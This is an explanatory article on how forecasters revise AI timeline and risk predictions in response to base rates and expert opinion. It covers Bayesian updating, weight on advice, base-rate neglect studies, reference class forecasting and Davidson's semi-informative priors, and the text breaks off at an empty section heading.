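# How forecasters revise AI predictions when shown base rates or opposing expert views

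## What does it mean to revise a forecast well?

AI forecasting means putting dates or probabilities on future developments in artificial intelligence. Forecasts usually concern AI milestones, which are defined achievements or consequences such as passing a particular test, automating an occupation or causing a catastrophe. A person's AI timeline is their estimate of when a stated milestone will arrive. These estimates differ widely, and only partly because people have access to different facts. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, report that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. So it matters how forecasters use new information.

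Suppose a forecaster puts a 60% chance on AI automating a certain occupation by 2035. A colleague shows her a list of thirty occupations that earlier forecasters expected machines to take over within a decade. Machines took over three. The thirty occupations are the reference class, meaning the set of comparable past cases, and the 10% is the base rate, meaning how often the event happened in that set. She then reads that an economist who has studied the occupation puts the chance at 20%. Any change she makes to her 60% after new information is an update. How far should the base rate and the economist's estimate each move her forecast?

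### Bayes' rule and the base rate

Probability theory gives an exact answer to anyone who can say how strong the evidence is. The answer is Bayes' rule, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it will happen divided by the probability that it won't, so 60% is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. In the form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) calls the odds ratio rule, rearranged:

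$$\text{odds after the evidence} = \text{odds before the evidence} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the event will happen, divided by the probability of seeing it if the event won't. Say a large trial of the technology fails, and the forecaster thinks such a failure is three times as likely if nobody automates the occupation by 2035 as it is if somebody does. The likelihood ratio is then 1/3, so her odds fall from 1.5 to 0.5, which is a probability of 0.5/1.5, or 33%.

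People who start from different probabilities can still agree on the likelihood ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that scientists often design experiments so that the likelihoods are known, but AI forecasters rarely know them. The factor of three above is a judgement, and a colleague could reasonably choose two or five.

A base rate is the starting point of the calculation. In medical screening, the prevalence of a disease in the population gives the odds before the test, and the test result supplies the likelihood ratio. For the forecaster, the base rate of 10% is odds of 1/9, and how she should revise depends on how she got to 60%. Perhaps she started from even odds, and what she knows about this occupation raised them to 1.5. Applying that same factor of 1.5 to 1/9 gives odds of 1/6, so she should drop to 14%. But perhaps she already knew the list, started from 1/9,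 and has specific evidence that multiplied the odds by 13.5. In that case she learns nothing new from the list and should stay at 60%. The right revision could therefore be a fall of 46 percentage points or no change at all, and an observer who sees only her two forecasts cannot tell which.

### Weight on advice

The economist's 20% is harder to handle, because the forecaster sees his conclusion without the evidence behind it. Psychologists measure the response to another person's estimate by the weight on advice, the share of the distance to that estimate that someone moves:

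$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{initial estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial estimate}}$$

If a forecaster goes from 60% to 50% after seeing an economist's forecast of 20%, the weight she gave his forecast is (50 − 60)/(20 − 60), or 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored his forecast, and 1 means she adopted it.

The customary benchmark is a weight of 0.5, which means moving halfway toward the advice. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets from general psychology, none chosen for a connection with AI. They treat this benchmark as the rational use of advice and estimate that people typically move about 30% of the way. The benchmark is conditional, though, since *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (2015) recommends averaging when the two people are equally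 competent or when nothing is known about which is better. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* credits Soll and Larrick with the point that an average weight can also mislead about individuals. If 60% of people move halfway and the rest ignore the advice, the mean weight is 0.3, even though nobody moved 30% of the way.

When the conditions for averaging don't hold, the same logic gives different weights. In *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning in Climate Change Preference Formation*, Druckman and McGrath (2018) set out the general model, in which an update depends on how far the new information is from the old belief, how confident the person was, and how credible she finds the information. For example, a forecaster expects an AI milestone in 2040, with a standard deviation of five years. An expert says 2030, and she gives that estimate a standard deviation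 of ten years. If their errors are independent, the right weight on the expert's estimate is the variance of her own forecast divided by the sum of the two variances, which is 25/(25 + 100), or 0.2, so she should move to 2038. If she were as unsure of her own date as of the expert's, the weight would be 0.5 and she should move to 2035.

When forecasts are probabilities, the right weight on the other person's view can exceed 0.5. If she and the economist both started from even odds and learned entirely separate things, she should multiply her odds by his. That gives 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.375, or a probability of 27%, which puts a weight of about 0.8 on his forecast. If they read the same reports, multiplying would count every report twice.

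### Very small probabilities

Percentage points are a poor measure of the size of a revision when probabilities are near zero, as some forecasts of human extinction are. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explainer, compares a revision from 1% to one in a million with one from 11% to 10%. Both are drops of about one percentage point, but the first requires evidence about 10,000 times more likely if the event won't happen than if it will, while the second requires evidence only about 1.1 times more likely.

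Comparing log-odds, the logarithm of the odds, solves this problem. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and a change of one bit doubles or halves the odds. The fall to one in a million is then 13.3 bits, and the fall from 11% to 10% is about 0.15. Evidence that multiplies the odds by a given factor changes the log-odds by the same amount wherever a forecaster started. The failed trial that took the forecaster from 60% to 33% would take someone at 2% down to about 0.7%. Both changes are 1.6 bits, although the first is 27 percentage points and the second is 1.3.

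Whether a forecaster looks stubborn can depend on the scale used to measure the revision. Someone at 5% who sees an estimate of 0.01% and moves to 1% has a weight on advice of 0.80 in percentage points but 0.26 in log-odds.

### When a small update is reasonable

A forecaster may have good reasons to barely change her estimate. It may already rest on a great deal of evidence, or she may have known the new information for years. She may also doubt the source, and that doubt can be justified. *Dimensions of Disagreement* (2023), a paper on how people and machines come to differ, gives the example of an adviser who contradicts himself on similar problems. Listeners may use his advice while growing suspicious of him.

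People also update too little through plain error. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) had 89 participants judge which way a cloud of dots was moving, with advice from seven artificial advisers of differing quality. For every trial, the researchers calculated the best answer available from what the participant knew. Participants gave their own judgement too much weight, even in a second experiment where they were told how accurate they and the adviser were. The task is a long way from forecasting AI timelines, but participants had no reason to prefer one answer over another, so wishful thinking is an unlikely explanation for the error.

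Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence partly by whether its conclusion is welcome, rather than only by how well it supports that conclusion. In an influential early review, Kunda (1990) argued that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only if they can construct a reasonable-looking justification. This makes motivated reasoning hard to spot, because a motivated forecaster will usually have reasons, and some of them may be good.

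The difficulty can be put in numbers. *The Fake News Effect* (2020), an economics paper, models a motivated reasoner as someone who behaves as if she had received an extra signal in favour of what she wants to believe. With the other common errors included, the model is:

$$\log(\text{odds after}) = \zeta \log(\text{odds before}) + \kappa \log(\text{likelihood ratio}) + \varphi m$$

Someone who follows Bayes' rule has ζ = 1, κ = 1 and φ = 0. If κ is below 1, they move too little on any evidence, which is called conservatism. If ζ is below 1, they neglect the base rate, and if it is above 1, they are biased towards what they already believed. The last term represents the motive, where m is its direction and strength and φ is its weight.

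Suppose the forecaster responds to the failed trial by moving from 60% to 50%, when the rule, with a likelihood ratio of 1/3, gives 33%. There are at least three possible explanations. She may think the failure is only 1.5 times likelier in a world without automation, in which case she disagrees about the evidence and 50% is the right forecast given her view. She may accept the factor of three but update conservatively, with κ at 0.37. Or she may apply the full factor of three and then let her wishes act as imaginary evidence worth a factor of two, which gives odds of 1.5 × 1/3 × 2 = 1. The two forecasts are the same in each case. Little (2021), in *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent*, generalised this with a model in which anyone with such motives has a "Fully Bayesian Equivalent", a person without them who would hold identical beliefs after any signal.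 Comparing how two camps respond to the same news therefore cannot, by itself, show that either is motivated.

### What would point to motive

Experimenters have found ways around this problem, nearly all of them outside AI. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) reviews the main ones. The simplest is to give people a signal that is true with a stated probability, so that Bayes' rule gives one correct answer. This is less realistic, because hardly any news about AI comes with a stated chance of being true.

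Thaler's *The Fake News Effect* uses a cleverer design. Participants first give a median guess, a number they think the truth is equally likely to be above or below. They then get a message that the truth is higher, or that it is lower, and judge whether the message is true. Their own guess implies that the two messages are equally believable. If people put more trust in the message they want to be true, neither their earlier beliefs nor conservatism can explain it. An AI version would have to use questions with known answers, such as past test scores, because nobody can yet check whether a message about 2040 is true.

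Little and Nunnari's own test varies the order in which people receive information, which should not affect the final belief of someone who follows Bayes' rule. They randomly assigned people to argue for or against a US ballot proposition, and told some of them their side before they read the facts and others after. Among those who learned their side afterwards, people arguing in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than people arguing against. Among those who knew from the start, the gap was nearly 12%. A parallel experiment, which varied whether people learned of party endorsements before or after the arguments, found no such effect. By analogy only, this suggests that having to defend a position on AI in public may bias how a forecaster interprets evidence more than simply belonging to a camp does.

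New topics can also help researchers tell whether people are fitting evidence to their politics or to their earlier beliefs. The Cultural Cognition Project, which studies how group loyalties shape beliefs about risk, points out that people who fit evidence to their politics should divide even over issues on which they hold no earlier beliefs, while people who fit it to what they already think should not. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) argues for examining the intermediate steps when AI systems analyse data, because an honest analyst with strong prior beliefs and one who is only looking for support can reach the same conclusion.

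The method closest to AI forecasting is to have forecasters write down in advance how they would update. A crux is a question that will be settled soon and whose answer would change someone's estimate of a later event. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) collected cruxes about human extinction from AI and asked forecasters how much each answer would change their estimates. When the first cruxes are settled in 2030, the researchers could compare the updates forecasters predicted with the ones they make. If forecasters update less than they predicted, the gap would need explaining, though other news in the meantime might justify it.

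### Stakes and the people who hold them

A stake is anything a forecaster gains or loses from the outcome or from holding the belief. It may be financial, such as shares in an AI company, or it may be work that AI could create or abolish. It may also be the reputation of someone who has published a date, membership of a group that shares a view, or the peace of mind of someone who would rather not expect a catastrophe. Some stakes depend on what happens, such as the job a translator may lose whatever she believes about AI. Others depend on what the forecaster says, since a commentator can damage his reputation just by changing his mind.

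Having a stake in an outcome does not establish that a forecaster is biased. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020) reports that preferring an outcome is not enough to produce motivated reasoning. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) warns that a stake can also distort the measurement of a belief without changing the belief. If a researcher pays a translator for accurate forecasts about automation, the money is worth more to her if she loses her job than if she still has a salary. She therefore has a reason to state a higher probability of automation than she believes, as a kind of insurance.

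Five groups recur in the evidence:

- Superforecasters are generalists selected for an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments.
- Domain experts are people chosen for their knowledge of the subject, whatever their forecasting record.
- AI company staff may see results before anyone else does, and their pay and standing can depend on the technology they are forecasting.
- Workers in occupations that AI might automate have a livelihood at stake in an outcome that they mostly cannot influence.
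- The public is everyone else, selected neither for knowledge nor for a record.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) draws on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute also ran the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which, according to Hadshar, included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.

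Comparing such groups is a weak way to isolate the effect of having a stake, because they also differ in many other ways. The crux study by McCaslin and colleagues included experts highly concerned about AI and relatively sceptical superforecasters. The researchers say they cannot separate differences in how people assess the risk from differences in forecasting skill or professional training.

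## How far do people move when shown a base rate?

Nearly all controlled experiments on this question come from general psychology. Their participants usually had no stake in which answer was true, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain their errors. In one classic experiment and a later replication, the base rate's effect ranged from less than a fifth to almost two-thirds of what Bayes' rule requires, and much of this variation came from how the problem was presented.

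### Engineers and lawyers

In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1973) gave 171 people the same five short personality sketches and asked how likely each was to describe an engineer rather than a lawyer. They told 85 of them that the sketches were drawn at random from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told the other 86 that the pool held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. One sketch described Jack, a careful and ambitious man with no interest in politics, who spends his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

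Nobody can say exactly how strongly Jack's hobbies point to engineering, but the design gets around this. Both groups read the same sketch, so its likelihood ratio (LR) cancels in a comparison of their odds:

$$\frac{(70/30) \times LR}{(30/70) \times LR} = \left(\frac{7}{3}\right)^2 \approx 5.44$$

People who heard "30 engineers" gave a sketch a 50% chance, on average, of describing an engineer, and people who heard "70 engineers" gave it 55%. Given the first group's average, the second group should have said 84% under Bayes' rule. In log-odds, the groups differed by about 0.3 bits instead of the 2.4 the rule requires.

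Participants used the proportions correctly when the researchers asked about a man drawn from the pool and gave no description, with typical answers of 30% and 70%. But when they read a sketch of "Dick", which the researchers had written to reveal nothing about his profession, they dropped the base rate, and the median answer was 50% in both groups.

The researchers offered a bonus for coming close to an expert panel's estimates, so participants had an incentive to be accurate and no reason to favor engineers. Each person saw one base rate before answering and never revised a forecast, so the difference between the groups' answers is a proxy for the update.

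A companion study showed that people may rely on evidence they don't trust. Researchers gave 114 psychology graduate students a sketch of "Tom W.", an orderly, rather dull student with a taste for corny puns, and asked them to rank nine fields by how likely he was to be studying each. More than 95% thought computer science was more likely than humanities and education, although another group had estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many students. The sketch supposedly came from projective personality tests, and the graduate students' median estimate was that predictions from such tests would be right only 23% of the time.

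### The dispute over base-rate neglect

Psychologists call this pattern base-rate neglect and have argued for decades about how complete it is. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman wrote that the two groups in the engineer experiment gave "essentially the same probability judgments". But the five-point gap between the groups, though small, was statistically significant.

Gigerenzer, Hell and Blank (1988), in *Presentation and Content*, suspected that people did not believe the sketches were drawn at random. If someone had picked a sketch because it sounded like a typical engineer, it would be reasonable to ignore the proportions in the pool. The researchers reran the experiment with 97 students in Constance, Germany. About half read that the draw was random, and their answers under the two base rates differed by 9.8 percentage points. The rest watched the experimenter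 fold ten sheets, marked on the back in the stated proportions, and put them in an urn, from which they drew one themselves. (The draw was a trick, since every sheet in an urn carried the same sketch.) Their answers differed by 17.3 points. Full use of Bayes' rule would have produced a difference of roughly 28 points, so by the researchers' index, answers moved 35% as far as the rule requires when people read about the draw and 63% as far when they performed it. In a second experiment, on soccer, where people know from experience how early and final results are related, Gigerenzer and colleagues could not distinguish the answers from Bayesian ones.

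Doubt about random sampling can't fully explain why people neglect base rates. *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977) used a problem about a hit-and-run accident in a city where 85% of cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A witness says the cab was Green, and tests show that he identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. The odds that it was Green are (15/85) × (80/20), or 12/17, which is a probability of 41%. The median answer was 80%, which matches the witness's accuracy and ignores the base rate. Most participants answered as part of their university entrance exams, so they had a strong reason to get it right and no reason to prefer either colour.

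She argues that people neglect base rates because they rank pieces of information by how relevant they seem and drop the less relevant ones. She cites an experiment by Lyon and Slovic in which participants chose between reasoned arguments for using the base rate, the witness or both. Half chose the argument that only the witness mattered. People did use base rates that they could see as a cause of the outcome. For example, a record showing that Blue cabs cause most of the city's accidents suggests that the company hires reckless drivers, whereas the number of Blue cabs in the city doesn't indicate how their drivers behave.

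Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, reviewed the literature and concluded that people almost always use base rates to some degree. They use them more when they have learned them through experience, when they can think of them as counts, and when the base rate is reliable and more informative than what they know about the individual case. He also objected to calling every departure from Bayes' rule a mistake, because base rates outside the laboratory are often ambiguous, unreliable and unstable. Ferreira, Assunção and Seruti (2023), in *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias*, go further and argue that the engineer problem has no Bayesian solution, since the sketches are stereotypes without numbers attached. That is a fair objection to judging any single answer, but it doesn't explain the gap between the two groups, because the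 unknown strength of the sketch cancels when they are compared.

Thomsen and Borgida (1996) replied to Koehler in *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?*, where they called his critique persuasive but overstated and argued that the Bayesian standard was worth keeping. Much of the disagreement is about which hypothesis the data should refute. The engineer results refute both the claim that people ignore base rates completely and the claim that people use them as Bayes' rule requires. In *A farewell to normative null hypothesis testing in base rate research*, Koehler (1997) accepted that researchers read the literature differently depending on which of these claims they start from. The two camps are compatible on how far people move, because people usually move somewhat, but less than they should if they accept that the base rate applies.

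### Counts instead of percentages

One way to get better answers is to change the numbers people see. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, wrote the same problems in two formats. Here is their best-known example in percentages. The probability that a woman of forty in routine screening has breast cancer is 1%. If she has it, the probability of a positive mammogram is 80%, and if she doesn't, it is 9.6%. What is the probability that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer? The calculation is:

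$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.80}{0.01 \times 0.80 + 0.99 \times 0.096} \approx 0.078$$

With counts, 10 of every 1,000 women have breast cancer. Of these 10, 8 get a positive mammogram, and so do 95 of the 990 women without cancer. Of the women with a positive mammogram, how many have cancer? Now the calculation is:

$$\frac{8}{8 + 95} = \frac{8}{103} \approx 0.078$$

Sixty students in Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' theorem, worked through 15 such problems. They reasoned their way to the exact answer 16% of the time with percentages and 46% of the time with counts. Counts seem to help doctors too. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) reported that physicians also reached the Bayesian answer 46% of the time with counts. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* describes a study of 160 gynaecologists, of whom 21% solved the mammogram problem from percentages and 87% solved it after learning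 to translate the percentages into counts.

Later work has also found that people do better with counts than with percentages, but with much lower rates of correct answers. McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, analysed 90 effects from 30 papers and confirmed the advantage. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, report that the averages in that meta-analysis were 4% correct with percentages and 24% with counts. In their own experiment, many people who received counts converted them to percentages and then failed to solve the problem.

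*The impact of problem domain on Bayesian inferences* (Pighin, Filimon and Tentori, 2024) reports the largest recent test, and the results are even less encouraging. In three preregistered online studies with 2,238 people, all using counts, between 14% and 17% answered correctly. Effort may explain part of the difference from Salzburg, where students' first sessions averaged over an hour, while participants in the first online study earned 63 pence for about five minutes' work. In that online study, nearly one answer in five repeated the base rate and ignored the new evidence, which is the reverse of base-rate neglect. This was the most common error the researchers could identify.

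These studies count how many people gave the exact answer, so they don't measure how far anyone moved. The count version also makes the base rate easier to use, because 8 and 95 already reflect how common cancer is and nobody has to weigh that separately. A forecaster rarely has numbers like that. Suppose that, in the earlier list of thirty occupations, early trials had succeeded in two of the three that machines took over and in nine of the other 27. The forecaster could then see that the chance of a takeover after a successful trial is 2 in 11, or 18%. A bare "3 out of 30" is easier to picture than 10%, but she still has to combine it with everything else she knows.

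### Predicting one's own projects

People who predict how long their own work will take have a stake in the outcome, and their past work usually gives them a base rate. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for the tendency to expect a project to go better than similar projects did, even when the planner knows about them.

*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) describes a team, including Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members estimated that the work would take between 18 and 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated this team as slightly below average. Yet his own estimate had been as optimistic as everyone else's. The team carried on with its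 plan and finished eight years later.

In Kahneman and Lovallo's terms, an inside view is a forecast based on the details of the case, including its plans and likely obstacles. An outside view sets those details aside and relies on what happened in the reference class. The story is one participant's recollection, so it can't show how common such behaviour is, but it is a rare case of people hearing a highly relevant base rate from a source they trusted and barely changing their estimates.

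Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) studied the same tendency systematically by asking 37 students when they would finish their honours theses. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took about 55. Only around 30% finished by their predicted date. They had also estimated how long the thesis would take if everything went as badly as possible, and the average estimate, 49 days, was still too short.

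Students in these experiments remembered earlier delays, but when the researchers had them think aloud, they talked mostly about their plans and seldom about past work. They also tended to blame earlier delays on one-off causes, such as a broken computer, which made each delay look irrelevant to the next task. This is the "my case is different" response. Every such explanation may be true, but it is a mistake to expect that nothing else will go wrong this time. Asking students to recall past assignments did not make their predictions more realistic. Their optimism disappeared only when the researchers also made them work out how that experience applied to the present assignment.

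Having a stake in the outcome may add to the error. Buehler and his colleagues found that observers predicted later completion dates than the people doing the work, and in a 1997 study, taxpayers who expected a refund were more over-optimistic about when they would file than those who didn't. Neither comparison isolates the effect of the stake, because observers also know less about the plans, and people who are owed money may differ from other taxpayers in other ways.

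### Reference class forecasting

If people don't give a base rate enough weight, a procedure can do it for them. Kahneman and Tversky proposed one in 1979. The forecaster makes an intuitive estimate, finds the average for the reference class, and judges how well such estimates predict results, expressed as a correlation *r* between 0 and 1. The corrected forecast is:

$$\text{class average} + r \times (\text{intuitive estimate} - \text{class average})$$

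If the curriculum team's intuitive estimate is 2 years, the reference class of teams that finished averages 8.5 years, and the correlation is 0.2, the corrected forecast is 8.5 − 0.2 × (8.5 − 2), or 7.2 years. This puts a weight of 0.8 on the base rate, measured in the same way as the weight on advice. The team should adopt the reference class average if the correlation is 0, and could keep its own estimate only if the correlation is 1.

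Bent Flyvbjerg, a researcher on large projects, turned this idea into a method for public works. He and his colleagues had collected 258 transport projects and found that costs exceeded the forecast in about nine out of ten, by an average of 45% for rail. His method, reference class forecasting, has three steps:

1. Choose a class of completed projects that is broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough to be comparable with the new one.
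2. For each project, compare the final cost with the forecast at the time of the decision to build, and arrange the overruns from smallest to largest.
3. Decide how much risk of an overrun is acceptable, read the matching overrun off the list, and add that percentage to the new project's estimate.

An early application, in 2004, was to a planned tram line in Edinburgh with a base cost of about £255 million. Half of the comparable rail projects had overrun by 40% or less, so a budget of £357 million would have an even chance of being enough. An 80% chance required adding 57%, for a budget of £400 million. The promoters' own figure was £320 million, including an allowance for surprises. Edinburgh eventually spent £776 million on a line that combined parts of two planned routes, so the result isn't a clean test of the forecast, but it gives no reason to think the adjustment was too large.

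The method doesn't require anyone to change their mind. Flyvbjerg argued that many promoters know their figures are too low and publish them to win approval. If so, showing them a base rate would achieve little. With a fixed addition, people with a stake in the project no longer decide how far the estimate moves. They can still influence the choice of reference class, since a promoter can argue, sometimes correctly, that a planned tram is unlike earlier railways and should be compared with other projects.

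## Which base rates apply to an AI milestone that has never been reached?

Forecasters of artificial general intelligence (AGI) have no earlier cases to look up, unlike the promoters of a tram line, who can check what earlier lines cost. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, defines AGI as computer programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. Forecasters who want a base rate for AGI must borrow one from events that resemble it only in some ways.

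Two careful people can both apply Bayes' rule correctly and still respond differently to the same statistic, because the rule doesn't determine which reference class to use. Someone who thinks AGI belongs with the cases behind the statistic will move their forecast most of the way towards it, while someone who thinks AGI doesn't belong with them will leave their forecast unchanged.

### The rival classes

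A natural reference class for sceptics is the long series of predictions that human-level AI was near. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) assembled 95 predicted dates and found that experts contradicted one another considerably. The most common prediction put AI 15 to 25 years away. Because of a spreadsheet error, the paper also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, which would suggest that AI researchers have no special insight into the question. Grace identified the error in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), and Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged it. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the main clue to the error was that Armstrong and Sotala's public dataset doesn't separate experts from non-experts.

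As long as nobody has built AGI, every prediction that it would arrive by a date now past must have failed. This record of failures therefore shows only that AGI hasn't arrived, and can't serve as a base rate for whether the next prediction will fail.

They are evidence about the people making the predictions. If people are equally likely to say "twenty years" whether or not AGI is twenty years away, the likelihood ratio of that prediction is 1, and a forecaster who hears it should keep her existing estimate rather than lower it.

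The reference class also depends on which predictions go into it. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five well-known cases, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference that founded the field and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticism of AI. A fair record has to include predictions made by doubters too.

Other reference classes are based on actual outcomes instead of predictions. Davidson's reviewers suggested several. One was ancient ambitions, such as immortality, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the Moon. People have achieved only the last of these. Another was the time between the first idea for a technology and a working version, which for flight ran from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers.

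Economic history is another possible source of base rates, because AGI could speed up growth by doing work that now needs people. Income per person in the United States has grown at a steady rate for 150 years, which counts against a sudden acceleration. Yet Davidson notes that several models fitted to world output over a much longer period predict that growth will rise significantly this century.

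For human extinction, the candidate reference classes are even further apart. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people worried about AI and sceptical forecasters worked together to find out why they disagreed. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they wanted strong evidence for a claim as extraordinary as extinction. On that view, AI belongs with other new technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity. The worried group saw AI as more like a new and more intelligent species. On that view, the relevant class is species that have had to live alongside humans, many of which are now extinct.

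Neither reference class gives a dependable base rate. Nobody could have recorded a human extinction, so a count of zero is less reassuring than it looks. The species class has no obvious boundary, since the extinction rate is high for large flightless birds on islands and far lower if every insect species is included. The fact that humans wiped out the dodo is also evidence about AI only if AI systems will have their own goals and the power to pursue them, which is much of what the two sides dispute.

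### Seventy years of failure

Davidson's method makes the choice of reference class explicit. It treats each year since 1956 as a trial that might have produced AGI, with a constant but unknown chance of success. A forecaster expresses her beliefs before the first trial as imaginary results, called virtual successes and virtual failures. With one virtual success and *b* virtual failures, she gives the first year a 1/(1 + *b*) chance of success. After *m* real failures, she gives the next year a 1/(1 + *b* + *m*) chance.

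To get the chance that the next *n* years all fail, she multiplies the yearly chances of failure, and nearly everything cancels:

$$\frac{b+m}{b+m+1} \times \frac{b+m+1}{b+m+2} \times \cdots \times \frac{b+m+n-1}{b+m+n} = \frac{b+m}{b+m+n}$$

The chance of success within *n* years is 1 minus that:

$$P(\text{success within } n \text{ years}) = \frac{n}{b+m+n}$$

Each of the 70 years from 1956 to 2026 counts as a failure, so *m* = 70. For the next ten years, *n* = 10. If *b* = 1, the chance of AGI in that time is 10/81, or 12.3%. If *b* = 299, it is 10/379, or 2.6%.

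The entire difference comes from what the forecaster believed in 1956. Setting *b* to 1 gives Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for someone who knows nothing about how likely success is. Davidson rejects it for AGI because it implies a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and 91% within ten years, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed so fast. The result also depends on the arbitrary length of a trial. If a trial lasts two years instead of one, the ten-year figure falls to 83%, and if it lasts a month, the figure rises to 99%. Setting *b* to 299 gives a chance of 1 in 300 in the first year and 50% over the first 299 years.

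After the same seventy years without AGI, the first forecaster cuts her chance for the coming year from 1/2 to 1/72, a 36-fold drop. The second cuts hers from 1/300 to 1/370, a drop of less than a fifth. Both have followed Bayes' rule exactly. The second revises less because she expected a long wait, so those years hardly surprise her.

The formula also limits what anyone can conclude from failure alone. With one virtual success and 70 failures, no choice of *b* gives more than 12.5% for the next ten years. To get below 1%, *b* has to exceed 920, so the forecaster must have thought in 1956 that the first year's chance was less than about 1 in 900. Some people say that AGI is very unlikely soon because researchers have tried and failed for so long. Davidson likewise concludes from his own figures that they are mostly relying on a belief that it was always going to be extremely hard.

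### Can the record choose between classes?

Davidson recommends that a forecaster who can't decide between the two starting points give weight to both and adjust the weights as evidence comes in. The chance of 70 failures in a row is *b*/(*b* + 70), which is 1.4% if *b* = 1 and 81% if *b* = 299, so the failures are about 58 times as likely under the second assumption. A forecaster who gave the two equal weight in 1956 should now give the first less than 2% and forecast a 2.8% chance of reaching the milestone in the next ten years.

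Seventy years of failure can nearly rule out the idea that AGI was easy, but they help much less in choosing between *b* = 299 (hard) and *b* = 999 (extremely hard). Seventy failures have a probability of 81% under the first and 93% under the second, so they barely change the weights. Yet the forecasts for the next ten years are 2.6% and 0.9%.

The table gives the first-year chance that Davidson drew from each of four reference classes. The third column gives the chance of AGI in the ten years after 2026, calculated by putting each of those figures into the formula above with one virtual success and 70 failures.

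| Reference class | First-year chance | Chance over ten years | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | At least 1/3000; 1/300 on a conservative estimate, 1/50 on an optimistic one | At least 0.3%; 2.6% or 7.8% | Most informative |
| High-impact technologies that researchers were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter assumption | Below 5.6% or 2.6% | Weakly informative |
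| Technologies that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 4.8% | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | About 4.0% | Least informative |

The class with the best data, the time mathematical conjectures stay unsolved, is the one that resembles AGI least, since proving a theorem may have little in common with building a general intelligence. For the class he considers most relevant, Davidson had a list of 11 scientific and technological achievements with a median completion time of 75 years. Such a list favours successes because people remember the fields that reached their goals, and he tried to allow for this in his conservative estimate. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

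### Davidson's own estimates

Davidson chose 1/300 as his central figure for the first year. With each calendar year counted as one trial, this gave a 4% chance of AGI by the end of 2036, as of the end of 2020. But a year in which thousands of people work on AI may deserve to count for more than a year in which a handful do, so he also tried two other definitions of a trial.

One definition of a trial was a 1% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers had ever done. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, compared with about 4% for the effective number of researchers in the United States as a whole. This faster growth fits more trials into the years before 2036 and raises the estimate to 8%. The other definition was a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing used to develop an AI system. Falling prices and rising budgets produce many more trials of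 this kind. The estimate rises to 15%, partly for that reason and partly because Davidson also gave weight to a later starting date.

The starting date is part of the choice of reference class. The count could begin in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have tried to automate their work since ancient times. Weighting every year equally would then lower the chance of reaching the milestone by 2036 to about 0.2%. But technology changed very slowly for most of that period. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the millennia before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the estimate was between 1% and 7%.

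For his overall forecast, he chose the initial weights by intuition, giving 30% to each definition of a trial and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. The result was an 8% probability of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% probability by 2100.

He also calculated that the central figure should fall from 8% to 4.6% if nobody had built AGI by the end of 2025. The drop reflects the shorter time left before 2036 more than the five additional years of failure. In the calendar-year version, the chance falls from 16/379 to 11/379, in exact proportion to the years left.

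### Objections to the method

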